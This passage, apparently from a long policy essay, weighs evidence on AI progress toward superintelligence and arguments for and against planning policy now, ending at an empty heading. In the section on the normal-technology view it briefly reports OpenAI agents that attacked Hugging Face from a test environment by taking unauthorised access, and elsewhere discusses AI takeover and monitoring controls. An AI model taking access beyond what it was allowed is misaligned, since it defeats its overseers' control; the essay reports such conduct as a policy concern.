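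The agent still fell short on nearly 59% of the projects. But the first result was a poor guide to how much freelance work AI could do about a year later. Even a score of 100% would show only that AI can match ordinary professionals on projects that a client has already defined.

OpenAI's figures on its own research suggest that its agents' ability to complete long tasks has improved faster than their reliability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If we fit METR's curve to these figures, the 50% horizon (the task length at which agents succeed half the time) grew from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon grew only from about 13 minutes to 16. This calculation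 is crude because it uses only two points for each month.

Naam also uses more of the data to estimate an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for impossible tasks and faulty tools, and 9 minutes for Google. Extrapolations from benchmarks give horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam concludes that the charts that seem to show superintelligence arriving soon are wrong about real work. These data come from developers, but a company would not invent such numbers to impress investors.

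Much of the gap could come from the people METR timed. Someone who knows a project well may work up to ten times as fast as METR's testers, so work that took them 27 hours might take an insider less than three. That is close to the 2.2 hours in OpenAI's data. This explains less of the gap at 80% success, where a three- to fourfold difference remains. Naam is therefore right to doubt that AI can reliably do long projects, but the data still show rapid growth in what it can do some of the time.

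### Independent forecasts

Several forecasters have moved their dates earlier since METR's report on Anthropic. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI Futures Project, which published the well-known AI 2027 scenario, has shortened its timelines. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz thinks there is a somewhat under 50% chance that a superintelligence able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027. Without a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

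These forecasters follow each other's work and were reacting to the same report, so their agreement is not much stronger evidence than one informed opinion. Most of them also chose this subject because they thought AI might be dangerous.

Surveys of AI researchers draw on a broader sample and produce much later forecasts. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. In a survey one year earlier, the 50% date was 2060.

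The researchers' answers depended heavily on the wording. The 50% date was 2116 when the question was about machines being able to do every occupation instead of every task. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The survey is good evidence that researchers disagreed and were unsure, but poor evidence for any particular year. It also predates nearly all the results described here.

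Recent short-range forecasts have a mixed record. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster recalls predicting a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a likely range of 15 to 40. When Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours early in the year, the prediction looked too low. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the prediction, though METR had changed the tasks by then. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, expected AI to speed up research by 15% to 30% in 2026. METR's estimate for Anthropic is well above that.

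### What the evidence rules out

Progress this fast on tests designed by outsiders shows that the developers have more than a marketing story. The mathematics shows that AI can surpass the best people at some serious intellectual work, but Epoch's results show that the best public models are not yet superintelligent. METR's findings make it unlikely that Anthropic was hiding a superintelligence in October, since the company's researchers still had to make the most important contributions to training.

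The time horizons, the index scores and the proofs all come mainly from checkable work, so they do not show whether AI will become as good at work that is hard to check. Anyone who counts them as three independent signs of approaching superintelligence will be too confident.

AI might not need good judgement in every field to become superintelligent. Much of AI research is itself checkable, because researchers can measure whether a new training method improves a model's scores. If automating that part is enough to produce models with better judgement, superintelligence could follow soon after the present gains in programming. If progress instead depends on choosing the right research direction, which takes months to prove right or wrong, models could keep excelling at mathematics for years without becoming superintelligent. METR found that AI mostly assists Anthropic's researchers and does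 little research entirely on its own, which is consistent with either possibility.

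## The case for planning before the outcome is certain

The evidence does not settle whether anyone will build superintelligence, and nothing may settle it until somebody does. The argument for making policy anyway has four premises:

1. The stakes are very large.
2. Some of the possible outcomes are irreversible.
3. Governments make law more slowly than developers improve AI.
4. Companies are spending heavily to build superintelligence.

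Governments should therefore start preparing for superintelligence before anyone can prove that it is coming. That could mean anything from training civil servants to forbidding research, and the premises support some of these policies much better than others.

### The size of the stakes

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate the stakes from how much research AI could do. They put the growth of human research effort at less than 5% a year and say the intellectual work AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast. This faster growth adds little to total research while AI does a tiny share of it, but that share can rise quickly. Suppose people do 100 units of research a year, growing by 4% annually, and AI does one unit, growing tenfold annually. After two years they do about equal amounts, and in the third year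 the total rises more than fivefold.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" concludes that AI would probably produce a century of technological progress in under ten years, though less in fields that depend on slow experiments. It illustrates this pace by compressing the years from 1925 to 2025 into one decade, which leaves about 200 days between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first atomic test. Even if the estimate is three times too fast, a century of change would arrive in about 30 years, so the premise of rapid change doesn't depend on the paper's exact figures.

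The danger would also fall on people who had no say in it. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) gives the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but bears her share of the risk.

The stakes also include the benefits. The same paper lists fast progress as an aim alongside safety, and points out that anyone hoping for medicine that greatly extends life has a personal reason to want superintelligence soon. Large stakes are a reason to have a policy, but they don't determine whether it should speed AI up or slow it down.

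### What governments cannot leave until later

The usual example of an irreversible outcome is an AI system taking control of the government. Unlike a bad tax, the decision to build that system could not be repealed afterward.

A sceptic could accept this and still think that alignment is the only problem worth preparing for, because a misaligned superintelligence would take over and make our other plans irrelevant, while an aligned one could solve our other problems better than we can. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree in some cases. For example, there is less point in searching for new drugs by hand if AI will soon do it far better.

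Some problems arrive too early for superintelligence to solve. People who already run a government or an AI company could use AI that falls short of superintelligence to make their power permanent. Superintelligence would then come too late to undo this, because those people would control it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come before an AI takeover, since it is easier for AI to seize power with help from people who already hold power.

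Waiting also rules out some solutions. Treaties take years to negotiate, and the politicians and chief executives who will make the crucial decisions may already be in office. Rivals can make bargains now that they could not make later. If the United States and China don't know which of them will get superintelligence first, and each extra unit of resources is worth less to them than the last, each should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resulting power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. For example, if a country values resources by their square root, and having everything is worth 1, the guarantee is worth 0.45 and the gamble 0.20. Once one side has won, it no longer has a reason to share. This is a good argument for negotiating early, but the agreement would have to bind a winner that nobody else could force to comply.

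Policies can also be hard to reverse. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the last significant international agreement on outer space has lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged. They take this as a reason to influence early rules, which may last, but it is also a reason to understand the problem before writing them. Bostrom and his co-authors would keep intensive global surveillance available as a last resort, along with a single authority able to stop any threat to its rule, though either could be as permanent as the disaster it was meant to prevent.

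### Slow law and fast AI

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as very slow compared with AI progress. In four years, AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Congress can take several years to pass a single law. If a bill took two years to pass, and the length of tasks AI models can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, the law would govern models that could complete tasks about 100 times as long as when it was drafted.

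AI can speed up technology without speeding up the people who have to respond to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare technology advancing ten times faster to a world where everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. At that pace, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

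Governments aren't always this slow. President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI in June 2026, which Amodei welcomed as a step towards a larger government role. But an executive order can only use powers the government already has, and the next president can cancel it. Creating new powers usually takes legislation.

The mismatch in speed doesn't mean that governments should write detailed rules early. Amodei cites the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's effects are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. He says Anthropic has run into this with its own safety policy. When a company sets requirements for future models in advance, requirements that barely matter can take 95% of the effort, while some of the largest risks are left out. A legislature can't revise its requirements as easily as a company can.

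Until June 2026, Anthropic therefore pushed mostly for transparency laws, export controls on chips and better data on AI's effects on jobs. Amodei now wants mandatory testing of frontier models and government power to block dangerous ones, because he thinks the risks have become definite enough. Even so, he wrote in June, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves", and recommended policies for the dangers emerging now, with foundations for a faster response later. The speed argument supports this position. A government can hire experts, get access to developers' data and decide who has authority to act, all without knowing exactly what superintelligence will be like.

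### What the spending adds

The developers' spending shows that they are serious, though not that they will succeed. They will probably not hold back unless their rivals do, which matters more for policy. Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's prospectus that the company would admit outside evaluators on its own but would take the other steps in its plan for slowing down only if the whole industry did. Anthropic has since acted alone in delaying one training run by about six weeks.

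Waiting may also make regulation harder to pass. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that as it becomes clearer who stands to gain power from AI, those people will defend it more strongly. A company that owes hundreds of billions of dollars for computers has a strong reason to oppose a law that would leave them idle.

### What policy for superintelligence would need

People disagree about what governments are for, so it is hard to say what they should do about a technology that would change nearly everything. Bostrom and colleagues get around this with what they call a vector field. They don't choose one political outlook. They ask how superintelligence should change the priorities of people with many different outlooks:

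new emphasis = *f*(present emphasis, special circumstances)

A socialist and a libertarian place very different emphasis on economic equality today. If superintelligence made the world enormously rich, both might move towards guaranteeing everyone a basic income, because it would cost so little. This reasoning gives a direction in which to move, whatever position someone starts from.

These are some of the directions they find:

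| Special circumstance | What policy would need more of |
|---|---|
| Events move very fast | Quick decisions with worldwide effect, or a way to slow development |
| Familiar assumptions stop holding | Laws and norms that governments can adapt |
| Failure to cooperate could be catastrophic | Drastic measures that are ready if nothing else would prevent disaster |
| Everyone bears the risk | A share of the benefits for everyone |
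| Wealth grows enormously | A small part of it for aims that almost nobody opposes |
| Digital minds may be able to suffer | Protection from mistreatment |

For example, paying every person a basic income of $40,000 a year out of 5% of world output would require the world economy to grow to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, or about six doublings. A government could promise its share now on condition that the growth happens, so the promise would cost nothing if superintelligence never arrived.

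*Notes on Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a post on the LessWrong forum, questions the point of listing such aims so early. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, criticises the paper more specifically for giving no necessary conditions. An aim like adaptability can count in favour of a proposal, but we can't use it to decide when to reject one.

Rost offers six tests that a proposal must pass, such as whether people can hold the authority accountable and shut it down. He applies them to a superintelligence with limited powers to govern, and finds that it seriously fails four. Better institutions might fix two of these failures. The other two need new political theory, because citizens could not follow why the system made its decisions or effectively contest them. Developing that theory takes a long time, which is a good reason to begin before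 anyone proposes such a system.

### A decision example

Whether to act now or wait depends on how likely superintelligence is and how likely we are to get a useful warning. The numbers below are illustrative.

Preparing costs *C* = 1. If superintelligence arrives, which has probability *p*, preparation averts harm worth *B* = 10. If we wait, there is a probability *q* that a warning comes early enough for us to prepare then, and we pay only in that case. The expected values are

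Acting now: *pB* − *C*

Waiting: *pq*(*B* − *C*)

Acting now is better when

*p* > *C* ÷ (*B*(1 − *q*) + *qC*)

The table gives the lowest probability of superintelligence at which acting now is better. The last column repeats the calculation for a policy that costs five times as much and averts the same harm.

| Chance of a warning in time | Preparation costs 1 | Preparation costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
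| 0% | 10% | 50% |
| 50% | 18% | 67% |
| 90% | 53% | 91% |

Two people who both put the chance of superintelligence at 30% can reasonably disagree about whether to start planning now, because they differ on how likely a useful warning is. One puts the chance of a warning at 50% and wants to start now, while the other puts it at 90% and would rather wait. More evidence about whether superintelligence is coming might not settle their disagreement.

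A warning is useful only if somebody notices it, governments believe it and there is still time to act. This year's record is not encouraging. Mowshowitz points out that anyone looking only at public models could argue that the pace of progress had barely changed, apart from one jump. The internal models made the faster pace clear, and The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. METR saw them because Anthropic gave it access, and even METR's team was surprised.

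The example leaves out false alarms. Suppose that if superintelligence isn't coming, there is a 20% chance of a warning that leads us to prepare unnecessarily. Waiting then becomes slightly less attractive, and the 53% in the table falls to 47%. Repeated false alarms could do more damage by leading governments to ignore a real one.

It also assumes that early policies work as well as later ones and do no harm. If Amodei is right about laws written too soon, these assumptions are a serious weakness. Suppose that a policy written now would avert only half as much harm as one written after a warning, and that the chance of a timely warning is 50%. Acting now is then worth 5*p* − 1 and waiting is worth 4.5*p*, so waiting is better even if superintelligence is certain. Acting now would be worse still if the policy entrenched a bad government or drove careful developers out of the field.

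Governments can also pay to improve their chance of a timely warning. If spending 0.1 on monitoring raised that chance from 50% to 90%, monitoring and then waiting would be better than waiting alone if the probability of superintelligence were above about 3%, and better than full preparation if it were below 47%. This is the best argument for transparency laws and for evaluators inside AI companies, since it appeals to people who disagree widely about how likely superintelligence is.

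### Policies that pay off either way

If a policy has a benefit *D* whether or not superintelligence arrives, acting now is worth *pB* + *D* − *C*. When *D* is at least as large as *C*, the policy is worth having no matter how small *p* is.

Several of Anthropic's June 2026 proposals, described in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, would also help against threats that already exist. The company wants firms that make synthetic DNA to screen for dangerous orders, and governments to build early-warning systems for outbreaks. It also wants help for operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure who can't afford good cybersecurity. Natural epidemics and ordinary criminals are reason enough to do much of this.

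MacAskill and Moorhouse also propose changes to government. As of 2025, British and American officials working on sensitive subjects could not easily use the best publicly available AI models. Fixing that, and paying enough to recruit technical experts, would be useful in almost any future in which AI matters.

Proponents of early planning compare preparation to home insurance, which is too late to buy once the house is on fire. The comparison fits policies that cost little if nothing happens, but some of the most important preparations have no second use. A government can't justify a system for shutting down a rogue superintelligence by its benefits for public health, for example. Anthropic admits that its plans for resilience are much less developed for loss of control and automated AI research than for other risks, and these two dangers are the most specific to superintelligence.

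### Rules that wait for a trigger

Governments can also decide now what they will do if AI reaches a capability threshold, a measured level of ability that triggers a duty such as stronger security or a halt. A sceptic who is sure that AI will never reach the threshold can agree to the rule because they expect it never to apply. If AI does reach the threshold, the government will already have debated how to respond.

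MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing on a trigger point for the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing 50% of the work of machine learning researchers. Without one, a series of modest advances might never seem serious enough to act on.

The measure that triggers a policy has to be reliable and change early enough for the policy to work. Anthropic's economic proposals use the unemployment rate, with wage insurance and training subsidies at about 5%, broader unemployment benefits at about 10%, and possibly a basic income if unemployment passes its historic highs. Governments already publish this figure, and companies can't easily manipulate it. But it rises only after people have lost their jobs. That may be acceptable for income support, which can still help them, but a safety rule needs to take effect before the harm it is meant to prevent.

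Computing power is easier to know in advance because a developer must plan it before training. Anthropic's proposed safety rules would initially cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and only those from developers with large AI revenues or research budgets. But MacAskill and Moorhouse use an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a developer could match a model just over the threshold with about a ninth of the computing after two years. Anthropic therefore wants to review the criteria at least once a year and eventually switch to measuring capability directly.

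A capability threshold also has to allow for the time it takes to respond. If the relevant ability doubles every 3.6 months and safeguards take a year to build, the ability will grow about tenfold in that time. The trigger should then be set at about a tenth of the dangerous level, when many people will think responding is premature.

### Anthropic's threshold declaration

Anthropic's declaration of 10 November 2026 is a recent example of a trigger in use. The threshold in its safety policy concerns AI speeding up AI research. KultureGeek's *Anthropic estime que Claude pourrait bientôt s'auto-améliorer... en partie* describes it as progress at about twice the pace the company would expect without a major contribution from AI. The policy applies if Anthropic observes or anticipates this pace, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să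 se îmbunătățească singură*.

The declaration was based on expectation. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares it with the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, published a day earlier, in which Anthropic says it doesn't think the model has met the threshold but is uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the card is about one model and the declaration is about where the company's research is going.

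Observation alone would not have settled whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. If AI accounted for 80% of the rise to 1.9 times the old pace, as METR guessed, the pace without AI would have been about 1.18 times the old one, so AI had multiplied the pace by about 1.6. Using the ends of METR's confidence interval, 1.5 and 2.8, instead of 1.9 gives multiples of about 1.4 and 2.1. The true multiple is probably somewhat higher, because AI was already helping before October 2025. METR's Ajeya Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes, read the same report and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

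If the policy had required proof, Anthropic could have kept arguing about these numbers while its models improved. Because the policy accepted an expectation instead, the safeguards came sooner, which is the better choice in the decision example when warnings are likely to be late. But outsiders can't easily check an expectation. A developer could announce one early to impress investors, or avoid forming one to escape the duty.

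The declaration didn't require Anthropic to stop. The measures Playtech and KultureGeek list are wider monitoring of what its models do internally, tighter security and more testing. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time. The company defines the threshold, judges whether it has been met and decides what follows. A law could give that judgement to somebody else and make the duty to respond binding. Letting a regulator update the measurements would avoid the worst of the rigidity that worries Amodei.

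### Huge stakes and tiny probabilities

Under the formula, a large enough harm justifies acting at almost any probability. Bostrom and his co-authors estimate that the stars within reach could support something like 10³⁵ human lives over the remaining life of the universe. They use the figure to show how much is at stake, not to justify a particular policy. But suppose somebody claimed that a policy that would kill a billion people would also save this future. The formula would justify the policy if its chance of success were more than 1 in 10²⁶. Nobody can estimate a probability that small, so the same reasoning could justify anything on the basis of a guess. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging.

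One reply is that the case for planning doesn't depend on such numbers. The decision example assumed benefits only ten times the cost, and the probabilities that forecasters give for superintelligence are not tiny. MacAskill and Moorhouse think an intelligence explosion is more likely than not this century. Even without counting future generations, a 1% chance that superintelligence would kill everyone now alive would mean an expected loss of about 80 million lives.

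Another reply is that enormous stakes add weight to the chance of doing harm as well as the chance of doing good. A global surveillance regime might save the distant future or ruin it by making a tyranny permanent. If we can't tell which is more likely, multiplying by 10³⁵ doesn't help us decide.

The objection still holds against drastic policies that rely on high stakes to make up for weak evidence. In the example, a policy that costs half of what it might save needs a probability of at least 50%, or 67% if there is an even chance of a timely warning. Someone who thinks superintelligence has a 20% chance of arriving should support monitoring, agreed triggers and cheap preparation, but would need a much better reason to support a policy that expensive.

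## The case against building policy around the developers' goal

Some critics of planning for superintelligence want much more regulation of AI and others want much less. Between them they make four objections: that superintelligence is a poor guide to what AI will do, that planning for it lets companies set the government's agenda, that this planning distracts from harms people already suffer, and that it helps bring superintelligence about.

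### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case against the concept of superintelligence in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed nearly everything but took decades. They accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable indefinitely, but they don't think people have to lose control of it.

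Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power, by which they mean the ability to change one's surroundings. People today are biologically much like their prehistoric ancestors, but tools have made them far more powerful. For people to lose control of AI, it would have to become very capable and then turn that capability into power. Most people who fear superintelligence expect a very capable AI to gain power, so they concentrate on giving AI good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather withhold the power. For example, an AI system can design a drug without having the authority to order the ingredients.

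They also see no useful sense in which AI could be more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. OpenAI defines superintelligence as almost exactly that kind of AI, so they are in effect predicting that OpenAI will fail to build it. They make an exception for a few tasks, such as chess, in which human limits matter so much that a person helping the machine adds nothing. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections and similar events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A system that clearly beat the best teams of forecasters would be good evidence against their view.

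In their account, adoption is the slowest step. Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had done well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting sepsis that doctors had already found. Electric power took nearly 40 years after Edison's first generating station to show up in productivity figures, because owners had to redesign their factories around it. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

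Narayanan and Kapoor think this delay gives people time to build controls. A person who must approve every action tends to approve without checking, and trusting the system's own values is risky, but there are many options in between. Operators can audit a system, give it access only to what it needs, and install circuit breakers that stop it when it passes a safety limit. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning its true probability might be zero. If a robot robbed a shop because someone had told it to fetch paperclips quickly, its operators would stop using it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

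The policy they recommend is resilience, which means making society better at absorbing shocks and limiting the damage. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the email is for marketing or fraud, but an email filter can catch the fraud whoever wrote it. They sort resilience policies into four groups:

1. Strengthening society in general, including the free press and fair labour markets.
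2. Building the capacity to respond, through research, transparency rules and technical experts in government.
3. Defences that help whatever AI turns out to be, such as early-warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.
4. Measures that help if AI is normal but could make a superintelligence harder to control, such as releasing models openly, promoting competition and having several regulators.

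They would adopt the first three groups in any case and the fourth cautiously, while staying ready to change course. But nobody can recall a model once its developer has released it openly, so being ready to change course helps least with open releases, where it is most needed. However, they argue that the usual alternative, nonproliferation, which means limiting who can have powerful AI, would concentrate AI in a few companies, and that a flaw in one model would then affect everyone who relied on it.

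They also reject multiplying the probability of a disaster by its cost. We have no set of similar past events from which to estimate the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, so the estimates are personal judgements and often differ by orders of magnitude. This is a serious problem when such a number is used to justify an expensive policy, but it matters much less when the policy is cheap. In the previous section's example, monitoring was the best choice at any probability from about 3% to 47%, so people whose estimates differed by a factor of ten could still agree to pay for it.

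### How the argument has held up in 2026

The economy has mostly behaved as the normal-technology view predicts. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 paper by Kapoor and Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, cites average economic growth, American unemployment below 5%, and rising employment even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable. In November, a columnist in Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* contrasted AI's spectacular mathematics with a bank chatbot that still couldn't sort out a funds transfer.

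In a note in September, Narayanan applied the same reasoning to AI research. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need engineers, and it is unclear how much better off their users are. He expects research to go the same way, with AI taking over any task that someone can specify and people doing the work in between that is hard to specify. METR's findings at Anthropic fit this fairly well, since staff who said AI made them 12 times as productive were improving their models only about twice as fast.

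Other results are harder to reconcile with the theory. The argument about the paperclip robot depends on AI getting power only when somebody grants it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had not first earned trust in smaller jobs. They were still in a test environment and took access that nobody had given them. Slow adoption elsewhere is also little protection against an accident inside an AI company, where staff start using a new model as soon as it works. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 claim that AI's risks come mainly from deploying it rather than developing it now looks too optimistic. However, the agents did little lasting damage, and better versions of the controls Narayanan and Kapoor recommend might have stopped them.

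Slow adoption doesn't prevent deliberate misuse either, as Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out in May, because a criminal can use a new model without first reorganising a company. Their case for safety from misuse depends on defenders having equally good tools and on governments paying for resilience. They oppose what they call extraordinary interventions, which restrict people before anyone has shown harm, fall on companies rather than wrongdoers, or bypass normal lawmaking. They think restrictions gain a few months at most, because open models are only months behind the best closed ones. They admit that governments have neglected resilience, which needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a company with one order.

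The theory also has an explicit exception. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine learning conference in July that the framework is correct unless there is a discontinuity, and recursive self-improvement is the obvious candidate. This does not worry him much, because he thinks a self-improving system would still need slow experience of the real world to become superintelligent. He may be right, but the leading developers are trying to bring about recursive self-improvement, the development that would most likely break the framework. Slow progress up to that point would not show that progress stays slow afterwards. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the LessWrong forum, makes the same objection.

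The normal-technology view is a good guide to how AI will spread through banks and hospitals, and a good reason to spend more on resilience. It is much less reassuring about what happens inside the companies that build AI.

### Who sets the agenda

*The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) describes a story in which superintelligence is inevitable and only the people building it can keep everyone else safe. A government that believes this story will tend to take its definitions, forecasts and draft laws from the companies building superintelligence.

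Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei means what he writes, but thinks his proposals suit Anthropic too well. Competitors would have to adopt testing that Anthropic already does, and Anthropic could revise the proposals whenever they got in its way. Amodei compares outside evaluators working inside AI companies to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that banks admit supervisors because the law requires it and imposes heavy fines if they refuse. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earn a fifth of what the Anthropic employees beside them earn, he argues, they will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic, and if Anthropic's backers match those salaries, the evaluators won't be independent. He expects them to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron, and wants the government to enforce the rules itself.

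David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026 and now co-chairs its technology council, also thinks Anthropic is acting in its own interest. In October 2025 he accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry controls the agency meant to regulate it. By the following August he was calling Amodei's preferred regulator a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences.

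When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Sacks told him to go ahead. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes his argument that Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier, so they can slow down without a new regulator or an exemption from antitrust law. This is a fair challenge to each company separately. But Sacks also suggested that the two agree not to build superintelligence, and antitrust law is meant to prevent this kind of agreement between dominant competitors to hold back a product.

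Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) makes the best economic argument for the capture charge. An audit costs roughly the same for any company, while liability for damage grows with what a product does. If audits cost $20 million a year, that would be about 0.03% of Anthropic's sales at their third-quarter rate, but half the sales of a startup that takes in $40 million. Anthropic's proposed rules would exempt small developers, so most startups would never pay, but the burden would fall on a small company trying to catch up with the leaders, the competitor they have most reason to fear. Charging for audits in proportion to sales would remove much of the leaders' advantage.

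Karpf and Sacks both doubt that METR is independent of Anthropic, and both think companies should be liable for harm. But Karpf wants a regulator strong enough to punish AI companies, while Sacks expects a federal department that approves models to end in "a surveillance and censorship state", according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats' Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). We therefore can't decide whether to strengthen a law or drop it just by showing that a company would profit from it.

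Companies also profit when there is no law. In May 2026 Sacks persuaded President Trump to scrap an order that would have required a long government review of AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, though Trump later signed a slimmer version. Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and NVIDIA's Jensen Huang stalled a plan for an industry-funded regulator. Sacks and his firm kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to KIOS's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). He replied that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars in other holdings and that the government's ethics office had approved the arrangement.

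The agenda-setting objection is a strong argument for governments to have their own experts, definitions and access to data. But ignoring superintelligence would not free a government from the industry's influence, since some of the industry's most powerful people are asking governments to ignore it.

### Harms that already exist

Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Andrea Miotti's call for a treaty, warns that frightening stories about AI could drown out "more sober public deliberation". Narayanan and Kapoor rank job losses in particular occupations, inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the press well above an AI takeover, because people using AI for their own ends will cause these harms whether or not superintelligence arrives. Legislators have limited time, so a debate about extinction plausibly leaves them less time to address fraud.

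Legislatures' actions suggest that the effect is weak. American states had passed more than 100 AI laws by December 2025, most of them on issues such as deepfakes and transparency, KIOS reports. The White House's March 2026 proposals to Congress began with protecting children, then turned to shielding households from higher electricity bills caused by data centres, according to Tree of Woe's *Understanding America's AI Action Plan, Part II* (2026). After winning the November elections, Democrats planned bills on data centres and companies' liability for harm, as well as on testing advanced models, Freedom Bunker reported. During this period, companies were talking about superintelligence more than ever.

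The clearest recent threat to laws on present harms came from people who wanted less regulation and had little to do with fear of superintelligence. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that it considered too burdensome.

This evidence is indirect. States might have passed 200 laws if nobody had mentioned superintelligence, and a proposal to Congress protects no one until Congress acts on it. The objection may also be stronger for research than for law. Narayanan and Kapoor complained in 2025 that safety researchers concentrated on what models could do, while almost nobody knew how criminals were using them. They identified a real gap but don't show that interest in superintelligence caused it.

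Some policies help with both kinds of harm. A rule requiring companies to report serious incidents would uncover fraud as well as agents that escape their tests. Other policies can reduce one kind of harm while increasing the other. If a government monitored every large data centre to find a secret superintelligence project, it would also gain new surveillance powers, and extra money or legislative time would not remove that conflict.

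### A self-fulfilling goal

If everyone believes that superintelligence is coming, investors fund it, rivals join in, and each company can cite the others as proof that nobody can stop it. Amadori and colleagues noted in 2025 that the number of efforts explicitly aiming at superintelligence had increased markedly. A Mint columnist reports that many in the industry believe the first company with a fully self-improving model will gain a permanent lead. The columnist doubts this, because rivals have usually caught up within a month or two, but the belief is enough to sustain investment.

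Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, criticise the related goal of AGI. They argue that it worsens six traps. One is the illusion of consensus, in which people use the same word for different goals. Another is the goal lottery, in which money or luck can select a goal with little scientific or social merit. The other four are that a vague goal makes claims hard to refute, hides political choices behind technical language, lets developers put off deciding what a system is for, and leaves too many people out of the decision. They want researchers to pursue many specific goals, try several approaches, and involve more disciplines and communities in choosing goals.

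The history of neural networks is an example of how much a field's shared beliefs can matter. Researchers neglected them for decades while the industry invested heavily in expert systems, which follow rules written by people. The neglect greatly delayed the methods behind today's AI but didn't prevent them, because a few people kept working on them.

Government policy could make superintelligence more likely by raising investors' confidence that it can be built. Suppose a project costs $100 billion and would be worth $1 trillion if it succeeded. Investors who care only about the average return will fund it if they think the chance of success is above 10%. If they think the chance is 8%, they decline. If the government then announces a national effort to win the race and their estimate rises to 12% as a result, they fund the project, and the money makes it more likely to succeed.

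But planning for superintelligence doesn't have to encourage its development. If the government instead announced safety rules that reduced the value of success to $750 billion, investors would need a chance of success above 13%, so 12% would no longer be enough. The objection is therefore much stronger against policies that treat superintelligence as a prize than against those that treat it as a hazard.

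Ignoring the goal would also do little to stop the companies that have already adopted it. Anthropic's contracts for computing power, for example, will remain in force whatever term officials use. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues address their advice to researchers and don't ask governments to ignore what these companies are doing. A public agency could follow that advice by funding specific goals, such as better diagnosis of a particular disease, while still preparing for what private companies are trying to build.

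It helps to distinguish whether superintelligence is possible from whether it is inevitable. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving" and urged the industry in the same post to rethink the assumption that it is inevitable.

### Policies both camps accept

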